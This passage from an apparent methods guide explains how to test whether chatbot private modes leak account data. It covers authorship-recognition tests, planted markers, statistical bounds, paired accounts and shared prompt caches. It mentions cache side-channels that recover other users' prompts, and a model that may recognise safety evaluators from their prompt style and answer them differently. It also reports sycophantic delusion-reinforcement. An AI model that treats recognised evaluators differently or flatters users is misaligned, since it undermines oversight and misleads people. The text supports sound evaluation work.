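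The next step is to change the account's display name. The blogger Patrick Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, changed it to "Unknown Visitor" before testing whether Claude could recognise the author of a text. This hides the tester's profile name from the model but not the email address, which can also reach it. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, once quoted the account owner's email address when asked who had written a text by that owner. The replacement name also gives the model information. "Unknown Visitor" may suggest a cautious tester, and an ordinary invented name may suggest a nationality. A study with several accounts should use the same replacement on all of them.

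The tester then switches off memory, web search, tools and connected apps. Private modes usually exclude memory already, but switching it off in the account settings helps if someone opens an ordinary chat by mistake. Without search, the model can't look up the tester or find a published copy of the test question. Without connected apps, it can't read the tester's email. OpenAI's safety summaries stay on even when all of these are switched off.

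When a feature cannot be turned off, the tester can ask the model not to use it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, did this in each prompt to Gemini because they could not turn off its web search. This may not work, so the tester should check the replies for links and other signs of a search. Avoiding search also makes the test less realistic, since many users leave it on, and a chatbot without it may do worse on recent facts.

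Location is harder to remove. When one user asked Claude in incognito mode what its context contained, the reply gave the user's approximate location as Bengaluru. Models can invent such details, but they are unlikely to guess the correct city. A virtual private network sends the tester's traffic through another place, which only replaces one location with another. For questions about law, prices or politics, where location could matter, the tester should record which location the provider saw.

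### A fresh account and a second person

A new account does not carry over data that no settings menu shows, such as the old account's safety summaries and classifier scores, or settings the tester has forgotten. The device and network stay the same. A new browser profile removes cookies that could link the two accounts, but it does not change the network address.

Wang and colleagues used both precautions. They created five ChatGPT, three Claude and three Google accounts, all on paid plans, and turned off personalization. Each of their five trials started in a new browser profile, and each question had its own chat. They rotated the trials across the accounts and found that the account used had no significant effect. Two or three clean accounts are therefore probably enough for ordinary benchmark questions.

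Prompts about violence or self-harm need more preparation, because they can lead to safety summaries. Each model under comparison should have its own account, and a long study may need several. This means paying for subscriptions and spending time on set-up. Results from a new account are also weak evidence of how the chatbot treats its regular users, who have a history.

A second person who repeats the test from their own account, device and network replaces everything personal to the first tester at once. If both get the same result, the first tester's account is unlikely to be the cause, though both runs still share the prompt, the model and the app's system prompt. The second person's account has its own context, so it needs the same preparation. The second person should also send some of the prompts before the first tester does, so that nothing the provider stored from the first tester's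 run can affect those answers. Repeating the test takes the second person's time and, if the prompts are secret, exposes the prompts to one more person and one more account.

### Repeating the test through the API

An API request with no system prompt and no tools contains no display name, preferences, memory notes or location unless the tester typed them in. The request still includes a key that identifies the customer, and the provider could still add something the tester can't see, so using the API makes hidden account context much less likely but doesn't rule it out. The tester should connect to the provider directly, because a gateway routes the request through another company. Claude Code is not a substitute for the API, as the quoted email address shows. Desai and colleagues used the API for most of their author tests to keep account details out of the models' context.

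Testing through the API is usually inexpensive. Desai and colleagues put the cost at $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol to judge 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words each. The bigger drawback is that the API lacks the app's instructions and other components, so its results may not apply to the product people use.

Wang and colleagues measured this difference by sending identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven chatbot systems and to the matching APIs within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, but some gaps were much larger. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app. On a test of whether a model avoids siding with whoever tells the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app.

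Wang and colleagues added each app's system prompt to the API request for five systems, using publicly circulated copies that may have been incomplete or out of date. The average gap between app and API, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The team could not confirm that the app and the API were running the same version of each model, so the cause of the gap remains unknown.

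The gap between app and API results doesn't always run in the same direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the app, they used new accounts and temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. Through the API, they used versions that OpenAI provides for studying the app's behaviour. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat more in the app. When they retested one API version two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so app and API tests run two months apart are a poor comparison even if the model's name is unchanged.

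Other measures also vary by access route. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that models gave less hostile answers to personality tests through the API. In the author tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the API.

If the app and the API give the same result, hidden account context isn't needed to explain it. A difference is harder to interpret, because it could come from leaked account context, the app's system prompt or a different version of the model. To find out whether account context is responsible, the tester should compare two accounts within the app, one clean and one full of memories.

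### Kelsey Piper's test

The journalist Kelsey Piper's private test for new AI models shows what these steps can and cannot settle. She pasted in about 1,000 words of her unpublished writing and asked who wrote it. She said in a post, quoted in SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), that models generally gave flattering wrong answers. That changed in April 2026 with the release of Claude Opus 4.7.

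In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper describes giving the model the first 125 words of an unpublished column about a television series. It named her as the most likely author. She was in incognito mode, with memory off and no information about herself stored in the account. To check that the app wasn't passing on account information anyway, she asked a friend to run the tests on his computer and also tried the API. Both gave the same result. She also tried other kinds of writing and compared Claude with ChatGPT and Gemini.

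| Unpublished passage | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not reported |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not reported |

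The wrong answers from ChatGPT and Gemini show that the passages were hard to attribute. They provide little evidence about a leak in Claude, because neither ChatGPT nor Gemini would have had access to Piper's Claude account. The previous Claude model, Opus 4.6, is a better comparison. A week earlier, it had firmly attributed the film review to Elizabeth Sandifer. If Claude's app had been supplying Piper's name, the older model would probably have used it too.

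Piper also tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names. Claude failed to name them, but for one friend it guessed Piper and another member of the same online chat group. Piper attributes this to friends picking up each other's writing habits. But if she ran that test from her own account, a leak of her name could also explain why Claude guessed her.

### Replications and failures

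Other writers got similar results. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes tests by the columnist Megan McArdle, who found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name her, and fewer words of a eulogy for her mother.

Stevens had published much less than Piper. After clearing the custom instructions, changing the name and opening an incognito chat, Stevens gave Opus 4.7 a new description of a jiu-jitsu move, and the model named its author. But Stevens also told Claude in the prompt that it had already identified this author from a few paragraphs of published writing, and that another Claude had included the right name among three guesses. These hints narrow the candidates to people who publish and who run such experiments. Stevens could not get the name using the instructions without the jiu-jitsu text, so the hints were not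 enough by themselves, though they may have helped.

The result was also unstable. Stevens got the right name at least 90% of the time on one day and about 15% of the time on another, under what seemed to be the same conditions. One reader tried Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 in normal and incognito chats, with custom instructions cleared, and failed all four times. Another got only the names of other bloggers from the same circle. People with striking successes are more likely to write about them, so anecdotes can't show how often the model is right.

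In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi tested the model with an empty system prompt and no memory, so it had no personal profile to read. Given two short messages, one of which mentioned a list of Finns, the model named Olli Järviniemi in 12 of 30 runs, "Oliver Järviniemi" in one, and Kaj Sotala, another Finnish blogger, in the other 17. In a separate test, Järviniemi shortened a 500-word essay sentence by sentence. Removing one awkwardly phrased sentence cut the correct answers from 6 out of 12 to none, which suggests that the model was using style as well as subject matter.

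Järviniemi also found that the question itself can influence the guess. Given only one bland sentence about a conversation with the writer's mother, the model most often named Scott Alexander when it named anyone. Alexander is a prominent blogger among the rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and AI. Someone from that community who asks Claude to guess an author is therefore more likely to get a correct guess than an outsider.

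Jeff Kaufman, another blogger whose findings Järviniemi calls broadly similar, gave the models two paragraphs from an unpublished post and one email. Opus 4.7 and the ChatGPT and Gemini models of the time named him as the author of all three. None of them recognised any of four college application drafts he wrote in 2003, whereas Claude and ChatGPT had both recognised Piper's old essay.

Stevens found that Claude Opus 4.8, released at the end of May, refused far more often and never gave the right name when it did guess. Another writer needed four turns to persuade it to guess, and the writer's name was not among its first twenty, although Opus 4.7 had recognised the same text at once. Opus 4.8 did identify that writer from a different text. The account data had presumably not changed between the two models, which suggests that the drop came from a change in the model. But Anthropic may have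 trained Opus 4.8 to avoid naming authors, and a model trained that way might also withhold a name that was in its context.

The clearest evidence that account context affects the answers comes from a reader of The Argument who at first could not reproduce Piper's result. Opus 4.7 kept naming Scott Alexander and Matt Yglesias, with and without incognito mode. The reader noticed that most of the guesses were writers listed in the account's personal preferences. After the reader deleted the preferences, the model repeatedly named Piper. Here the account context produced wrong answers, and a tester who stopped after the first few runs would have reported a failed replication. Piper's passages were already public when the reader ran the test, so a run with web search on might have found them.

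### Which explanations the controls exclude

The table lists eight explanations for a correct guess and six controls. "Yes" means that the control excludes the explanation, assuming that any second account is also clean.

| Explanation | Settings cleared, name replaced | Incognito mode | Search off | Second person's account | API, no system prompt or tools | Instructions without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
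| Writing style | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Account name | Yes | Not documented | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Preferences | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Memory | No | Yes, by Anthropic's terms | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Web search | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Caching | No | No | No | Only if that person goes first | No | No |
| Training on earlier guessing games | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
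| Hints in the prompt | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |

The last control is partial because a stored name or hint might affect the guess only when combined with the passage. Caching is an unlikely explanation, since a properly working cache saves computation without changing the answer.

Another reader of The Argument suggested that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on chats in which Piper asked Claude to name an author. The model might then name her whenever someone asks that question about a vaguely similar text. Piper did ask each new model this question, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether her chats entered the training data. No session setting can rule out this explanation, because the effect would be in the model's weights.

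Later evidence from many more writers makes it less necessary to explain such results by past guessing games with Claude. Desai and colleagues gave models 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The text and authorship of the reviews had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2, used through the API without search or a list of candidates, named the right reviewer for 55% of them. The reviews came from 3,342 people, few of whom can have played guessing games with Claude. The model named the right reviewer for 76% of reviews by the people it rated as most familiar, and for none by those it rated as unknown.

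Some of this ability comes from knowing who works on what. For each of 34 recent papers, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only five keywords and asked it to name two researchers working on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. Given the title and abstract, it did so 53% of the time, and when it read the full text and had to name the author, it was right 76% of the time. In Piper's case, "style" may therefore include her subjects and opinions as well as her phrasing.

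Together, Piper's API run and Järviniemi's repeated runs without a profile are strong evidence that Opus 4.7 could recognise Piper from the text without any account data. Piper doesn't report the number of runs, so we don't know how often it would have succeeded. It is also unclear how much her prompts helped. For the film review, she told Claude that the passage belonged to a series of author-identification tests and asked it not to search, which is a weaker safeguard than turning search off.

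Her test also doesn't show that incognito mode was working. If Claude can name her from the text alone, it will give the same answer whether or not the app also leaks her name. Someone with no published writing would be a better subject. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, 91 stories were by people Opus 5.5 didn't know, and it named none of those writers. If a model names such a person in an incognito chat with search off, a leak is a much better explanation than the writing.

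A model may also recognise evaluators who publish a lot by the way they write their prompts. A well-known safety researcher who writes in their own style could get the answers that the model gives to safety researchers, even on a new account. That would breach inward isolation without any failure by the provider. Having someone else write the prompts avoids this problem. Rewriting the prompts with another model helps less. When Desai and colleagues used a model to rewrite a set of private peer reviews, the share that two models attributed correctly fell from about 41% to about 15%.

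### Swapping authors and accounts

A stronger design varies the author and the account separately. Suppose two writers, Ana and Ben, each have plenty of published work and a Claude account with their own name and memories. Each writes 40 new passages, and the tester sends every passage from both accounts, in a separate incognito chat each time. The accounts keep their names and memories because the test is meant to show whether incognito mode prevents Claude from seeing them. The tester deletes the preferences, which Claude is already known to read.

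Every prompt states that the user wrote the passage. This is false in half the runs, but it gives the model a reason to use any account data it has. Search is off. Half the passages are sent from Ana's account first and half from Ben's first, so that the order can't favour either account.

The tester then counts how often the model names Ana. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Passage and account | If style is the cause | If account data is the cause | If both contribute |
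|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's passage, Ana's account | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Ana's passage, Ben's account | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| Ben's passage, Ana's account | 2% | 70% | 12% |
| Ben's passage, Ben's account | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Writers who test their own work from their own accounts see only the first row, where style and account data both give 70%. The middle rows distinguish the two causes. If style is the cause, Ana's name follows her passages to Ben's account. If account data is the cause, her name stays with her account and appears for Ben's passages tested there. Piper's friend supplied the equivalent of the second row. A general preference for Ana's name, perhaps from guessing games in the training data, would instead raise the figures for Ben's passages equally on both accounts.

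When both causes contribute, the tester can calculate the size of each:

effect of the account = (80 + 12)/2 − (60 + 2)/2 = 46 − 31 = 15 points

effect of the passage = (80 + 60)/2 − (12 + 2)/2 = 70 − 7 = 63 points

In this invented case, the model relies mostly on the text, but incognito mode is leaking something that raises the chance of Ana's name by 15 percentage points on average.

The number of passages matters because the answers vary from run to run. When Desai and colleagues ran the same Reddit comments five times, Fable 5.2 gave the same name every time for only about a third of them. If we treat the runs as independent, the 15-point account effect has a margin of error of about 11 points either way with 40 passages per writer, so the effect is only just distinguishable from chance. With 200 passages per writer, the margin falls to about 5 points.

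## Planting markers to test for carry-over between sessions

Clearing an account removes only what the tester can find. To check whether anything else passes between sessions, the tester can plant a marker (a unique invented string or fact) in one session and try to get it back in another. This can test whether a private chat uses memory or adds to it, but it can't detect stored copies that never affect a reply.

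*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) is the closest scholarly test, though it examined deleted memory rather than private modes. The researchers invented two people with about 83 personal facts each, from blood type to a mother's maiden name. They mentioned these facts in ordinary chats on free accounts at ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. Then they asked for the facts in new chats, both before and after deleting the chat history and memory. The results, from about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, show several problems that a test of private modes must also handle.

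### Choosing and planting markers

A good marker is a fact that a chatbot might plausibly store but nobody would guess. "My tortoise's name is Velmet Quorrin" works because the tester can later ask for the name without giving it away. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests methods for keeping a model's prompt secret, uses other markers, including 64 random hexadecimal digits and false statements such as "the sun rises in the west". The digits are practically impossible to guess, but a memory feature that summarises chats may drop them. The statement about the sun isn't unique, so a model could produce it without a leak.

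Drawing the names at random from long word lists is safer than having a chatbot invent them, because the chatbot under test may tend to produce the same ones. Jarin and colleagues used a model to write their facts, but they told it to avoid common names and predictable patterns, and used an older model, GPT-2, to check that the results were improbable. The tester should keep the list of markers in an offline file, since a connected app could read an email or an online document.

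Each session needs its own marker name, so that a recalled name identifies the session it came from. The tester can work the name into an everyday request, such as one for a birthday card for a tortoise with that name. Adding "please remember this" in half of the sessions helps, because some memory features store little unless the user asks. When Jarin and colleagues mentioned facts in passing, Claude stored 31% of them and Copilot 40%. When they pasted in text that contained cues such as "remember", the figures rose to 47% and 65%.

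The pair of sessions determines what the test can show.

| Marker planted in | Marker requested in | What a recalled marker shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Private chat | Inward isolation failed |
| Private chat | Ordinary chat, same account | Outward isolation failed |
| Private chat | Another private chat | Both failed |
| Any chat, first account | Any chat, second account | Information crossed between accounts |
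| Ordinary chat, memory on | Ordinary chat, memory on | The test can detect a leak (positive control) |
| Nowhere | Each kind of chat | The model guessed correctly (negative control) |

The delay between the two sessions matters too. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) found that one Google search could influence the next for about ten minutes. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters also got results about its shop in Hawaii. A test the next day would have missed this. But if a chatbot updates its memory overnight, a test after one minute would find nothing. The tester should therefore use separate markers for delays of a minute, an hour, a day and a week. With Gemini, delays shorter and longer than 24 hours would also help clarify Google's vague statement about using the last 24 hours of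 a chat.

### Positive and negative controls

A test that finds no carry-over is little evidence of isolation until the tester has shown that the same method can detect a leak. The basic positive control is an ordinary chat, with memory on, that recalls a marker from an earlier ordinary chat. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows that ChatGPT can display the notice "Updated saved memory" after storing something, which makes it easy to confirm that the marker was stored. A missing notice doesn't prove that nothing was stored. In the tests by Jarin and colleagues, direct questions revealed more facts than the apps' memory pages did, by an average of 21 percentage points.

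Retrieving a marker in an ordinary chat also doesn't show that the same question would work in a private one, where the app may give the model different instructions. Some private modes allow a better control. Claude reads personal preferences in incognito mode, so the tester can put a marker in the preferences and ask for it in an incognito chat. In ChatGPT, the tester can ask for a marker saved in memory during a personalized temporary chat, which can use memory. If the marker appears there but not in an unpersonalized temporary chat, the personalization setting probably caused the difference.

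Even when the control works, the test may miss most leaks. Jarin and colleagues asked direct questions with all memory features on, and only 27.5% of replies gave the right fact, averaged over the five chatbots. Some facts had never entered memory, and in other cases the model had the fact but didn't give it. If a private mode leaked as much as ordinary memory, a tester asking the same questions would fail to get the right fact about three times out of four.

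For the negative control, the tester asks about markers they never planted, such as the name of a parrot that no chat has mentioned. The share of correct answers is the rate of lucky guesses, which should be zero for a random two-word name but could be high for facts like marital status or whether someone drinks alcohol.

The deletion results show why this rate matters. Jarin and colleagues deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows how often replies to direct questions contained the right fact.

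| Chatbot | Facts mentioned in passing | Facts pasted in with memory cues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Lucky guesses could account for part of these figures. They are unlikely to explain Copilot's 23.8%, because the same kinds of question produced only 1.9% in the other round, although Copilot also declined to answer more often in that round. ChatGPT's figures were similar in both rounds, which fits either a steady rate of guessing or a steady leak. But its correct answers included a history of ulcerative colitis, which a model is unlikely to guess. Asking about facts that were never planted would have measured the guessing rate directly.

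Claude's 0.6% leak rate may be a grading error. The researchers used two language models to grade the replies, and the better one agreed with human labels 99% of the time. An error rate of 1% could produce three false leaks in 300 clean trials. If the markers are random names, the tester can search the replies for the exact string and read any near misses.

### Asking in more than one way

The wording of a question affects what a model reveals. In tests by Jarin and colleagues, Copilot responded that it had no birth date for the user, but disclosed the date when the prompt was worded differently. Replika never gave the user's legal name when asked for it directly, but gave it 75% of the time when asked to complete a sentence.

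The tester should ask directly in some trials ("Do you know my tortoise's name?") and set a task in others ("Write a name tag for my tortoise"), because neither approach worked best throughout. With all memory on, direct questions recovered 27.5% of the facts and tasks recovered 20.0%. After the researchers deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory, tasks recovered slightly more than direct questions, 24.5% against 23.8%. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which studies how models memorise planted secrets during training, also warns that a low risk under one method of questioning doesn't establish a low risk under another.

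Each wording needs its own positive control. The tester should also open a new chat for every attempt and avoid typing the correct answer, which would plant the marker again.

### What a clean result bounds

Suppose that each trial has the same independent chance p of revealing a marker. The chance of seeing no leak in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

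upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A higher leak rate would have produced at least one recalled marker more than 95% of the time. The third column below gives the larger bound that applies if the test detects only 27.5% of leaks, as direct questions did in the study of ordinary memory. It is the original bound divided by the detection rate. The last column assumes perfect detection.

| Clean independent trials | Upper bound, every leak detected | Upper bound, 27.5% of leaks detected | Chance of missing a leak that occurs in 1 session in 1,000 |
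|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 35% | 97% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 11% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5% |

Small tests can therefore sound more reassuring than they are. *Do LLMs Retain or “Leak” Retrieved Knowledge* (Bhan, 2026) reports a test by the marketing firm Search Atlas, which gave six chatbots the answers to 30 questions about invented or unpublished facts and then asked the questions again. None reproduced an answer. For each chatbot, 30 clean trials are still compatible with a leak in almost one session in ten. Even that bound assumes that the test could detect a leak, but the firm left web search on and ran no positive control.

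### When trials are not independent

Repeated sessions on one account are rarely independent, because a leak may affect some accounts and not others. Let m be the number of sessions per account and ρ (rho) the correlation between sessions on the same account. At ρ = 0 the sessions are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 either all of an account's sessions leak or none do. A standard correction gives

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

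With 10 accounts, 30 sessions on each and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 sessions are equivalent to about 19 independent trials (300 / 15.5). The upper bound rises from 1% to about 14%. If the test also detects only 27.5% of leaks, the bound is about 52%, so 300 clean sessions would not rule out leaks in half of all sessions.

Adding accounts helps much more than adding sessions. A hundred accounts with three sessions each also make 300 trials, but at the same correlation they count as 150 independent ones, which gives a bound of 2%. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because every outcome is the same, so they have to assume a value. The most cautious choice is ρ = 1, which counts each account as one trial. Ten clean accounts then give a bound of 26%.

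### Mistakes that spoil a marker test

Some mistakes hide a leak, while others produce a false alarm.

| Mistake | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No positive control | A test that can't detect leaks looks like a clean result |
| Guessable markers | Lucky guesses look like leaks |
| Refusals read as absence | The model may have the marker but withhold it |
| Web search left on | The model may find a marker online, or answer from search results and ignore the account |
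| Too few accounts | The test may miss the accounts that leak |

A tortoise's name is a better marker than an invented passport number because chatbots refuse more often when asked about identifiers. When Jarin and colleagues used indirect or pressuring prompts, Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of its replies. Across the chatbots, such refusals were most common for identifiers like passport numbers, at 31.3%, and rare for preferences, at 4.8%.

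The tester should count refusals separately and leave them out of n. If 27.5% of 300 replies are refusals, about 217 usable trials remain, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 1.4%. This correction assumes that the model refuses equally often whether or not it has the marker. If it refuses mainly when it has the marker, the refusals themselves are evidence of a leak. The tester can check for this by comparing the refusal rates for planted and never-planted markers.

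### Influence without recall

A model can also use stored information without repeating it. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday questions for which the user needed certain facts to decide well or stay safe. Adding one line to the model's memory, "Prefers short, simple answers", made every model leave out such facts more often. The share of answers with a critical omission rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

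A search for markers would find nothing in these answers, but the same line could lower the model's score on a test of safety advice if it reached a private chat.

*Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents' memory, includes an example that testers can use as an indirect probe. A user mentions owning a cat and, weeks later, asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are toxic to cats, so the stored fact should change the answer even though the question doesn't mention animals. The tester can mention a cat in an ordinary chat, ask about lilies in a private one and count the warnings about cats. Some models may warn about pets anyway, so the tester also needs answers from an account that has never mentioned a cat for comparison.

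### Comparing paired accounts

This kind of comparison comes from research on web search. Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users and had each run 80 searches. Whenever a participant searched, two nearly empty control accounts sent the same query at the same time. Differences between the two controls could not come from personal history, so they measured the noise. Participants' results differed from a control's more often than the controls' did from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. The researchers attributed this excess to personalization.

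They then built artificial accounts that differed in one feature at a time and ran 120 searches a day on them for 30 days. Only being logged in and the location of the user's internet address had a measurable effect, while age, gender, search history and clicks had none. But much of the personalization on real Google accounts also involved location, even though all the searches reached Google through the researchers' own server, so real accounts evidently supplied location information that new ones lacked. A chatbot tester who uses only new accounts may miss leaks of data that builds up over years.

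To adapt the design to a private mode, the tester needs one group of accounts with many saved memories and two groups with none, all on the same plan and network. Every account sends the same prompts in private mode at about the same time. The difference between the two groups without memories measures the noise, and the difference between the accounts with memories and those without measures the noise plus any leak. The tester then repeats the comparison in ordinary chats with memory on. If the memories make no difference there either, the test can't detect their influence, and the private result is not evidence of isolation.

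Even identical accounts will give somewhat different scores. Wang and colleagues, who compared chatbot apps with APIs, found that when they asked an app the same question twice, both answers were right or both were wrong 94.8% of the time. They also ran 200 questions about social bias on three accounts per provider, three times each. The three Claude Sonnet accounts scored within 0.6 points of each other, but the ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. That spread could be chance, but a tester comparing one account that had memories with one that had none might easily have mistaken a three-point gap for a leak. Using several accounts per group and assigning the memories at random makes this mistake less likely.

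The tester can analyze the results using the method in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026). Hagar paired each answer given with a memory to one given without it, then randomly swapped the "with" and "without" labels within pairs 100,000 times. If the real difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. When several pairs come from the same account, the tester should swap all of that account's labels together, because its answers aren't independent.

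A test with ten questions will rarely detect a difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that the influence is small. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a study of robots' memory, requires more of its irrelevant-memory controls than finding no difference. The whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie within a margin fixed in advance. In a chatbot study, that margin is δ, the threshold for a material influence.

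Giving both groups the same prompts makes this standard much easier to meet. Suppose δ is two percentage points and the model refuses half of the prompts. With unrelated prompts, each group needs about 3,400 answers, even if the observed refusal rates are identical. With the same prompts, about 350 pairs of answers are enough if repeated answers agree 94.8% of the time. Refusals may vary more than benchmark answers do, and correlation within accounts raises both sample sizes, so the tester should measure the noise in a small trial first.

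### Recent audits of chatbots

Audits of personalization give some idea of how large an effect leaked memory could have. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users enter 13 prompts in their own accounts, and sent the same prompts repeatedly through the APIs. When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but 35% of those from users' accounts. This comparison can't separate the effect of memory from other differences between app and API. Participants were also told to start a new chat for every question, but 4 of the 32 shared chats that the researchers could check contained earlier conversation.

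Hagar tested the effect of memory on six current models in an open test system. Over 3,000 trials, the models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the ten search results stayed the same and only the memory line changed. A line saying that the user liked a certain publisher raised the share of answers that cited it among the first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A line about a houseplant on the user's desk, used as a placebo because any added text might change an answer, had no detectable effect. *HUSH-Bench* (2026), which studies how models use sensitive history, includes a similar control, comparing answers with sensitive memories, neutral memories and no memories across 12,000 responses from each of four models.

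Not every memory has such a visible effect. In Hagar's experiment, telling the models that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker produced no significant change in the political balance of their sources. A tester who filled an account with facts like these might find no difference in private mode even if all of them leaked. A stored preference for a little-known publisher would be a much better marker. If it leaked into private chats and had an effect as large as in Hagar's test, about 50 answers from each group would normally reveal it, provided the accounts otherwise behaved alike.

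## Testing for caches shared between users

A marker test searches a model's replies for stored information. Providers also store intermediate computation from recent prompts in a prompt cache, and reuse it when a later prompt starts the same way. This normally leaves the replies unchanged, so a marker test would normally miss it. But the cache outlasts the request that filled it, and its reuse can be measured because it makes the later answer faster and cheaper. If two customers share a cache, either can use these differences to learn something about the other's prompts.

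### How a prompt cache works

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first token of its reply. For each token, it computes numbers called keys and values, which it reuses when it processes later tokens. In chat models, these numbers depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so two prompts produce the same numbers up to the point where they differ. A provider can save the numbers and reuse them for later prompts that begin the same way. If an evaluator sends 500 questions that all begin with the same 3,000-token grading guide, the model may need to process the guide only once. If the first word of the guide changes, the saved numbers no longer apply from that word on, and the model has to process the guide again.

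Caching saves more time on longer prompts. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that replies to cached prompts started 7% sooner than replies to uncached ones at 1,024 tokens, and 67% sooner above 150,000 tokens. Many APIs also report how many input tokens came from the cache, since customers pay less for those tokens.

The table shows the caching rules for API customers in late 2026, according to OpenAI, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and DeepSeek's *Context Caching*. DeepSeek's rule on sharing comes from its 2024 announcement of context caching.

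| | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares a cache | One organization, within one region | One workspace on Anthropic's own API; one organization on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | One user |
| On by default | Yes | No, apart from some tool results | Yes |
| Shortest prompt cached | 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later | 512 tokens for the newest models, up to 4,096 for some older ones | Not stated |
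| Lifetime | At least 30 minutes for GPT-5.6 and later; at most 24 hours | At least 5 minutes, or 1 hour on request | Usually a few hours to a few days after last use |
| Place of storage | May include encrypted storage attached to the processors | Memory only | Disk |

Here, an organization is a group of users who are billed together, such as a company or research group, and a workspace is a division within it.

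### What a shared cache reveals

Suppose a team runs an unpublished benchmark in which every prompt starts with the same long instructions, and an outsider sends those instructions to the same model. If the reply shows a cache hit, meaning that the provider reused stored computation, then someone else sharing that cache sent the same text recently. The outsider needs a copy of the instructions to run this check, and it doesn't reveal who else sent them, which questions followed or what the model answered.

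In some experiments, researchers have recovered parts of other users' prompts from shared caches. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews this work, which includes demonstrations on widely used open-source server software. Attempts on commercial services have had limited success, but a team with secret prompts should assume that a shared cache could reveal the text of those prompts as well as the fact that they were used.

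A shared cache breaches strict isolation because one customer's response time can depend on another's prompts. This rarely matters for a study of refusal rates or political slant, since Anthropic and OpenAI both state that caching doesn't affect how the model generates its output. But caching may occasionally change results slightly. In 2024, researchers repeatedly sent identical text to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. The numbers differed by roughly 0.0001 or less when the response was fast enough to indicate a cache hit. The researchers suspected that the cache stored its contents with less precision. In principle, such a difference could change a chat model's answer, as a change in batch size can.

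Some systems also cache finished answers and return a stored one when a new prompt resembles an old one. This would ruin repeated trials, because the second answer would be a copy of the first. A tester who gets identical long replies at a normal temperature setting should check for this.

Prompt caches are also separate from logs, memory and training data, so a clean cache test is no evidence about any of these.

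### The 2024 audit

Gu, Li and colleagues developed a way to detect caches from response times and tested it on 17 API providers in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They used accounts they controlled to compare two procedures.

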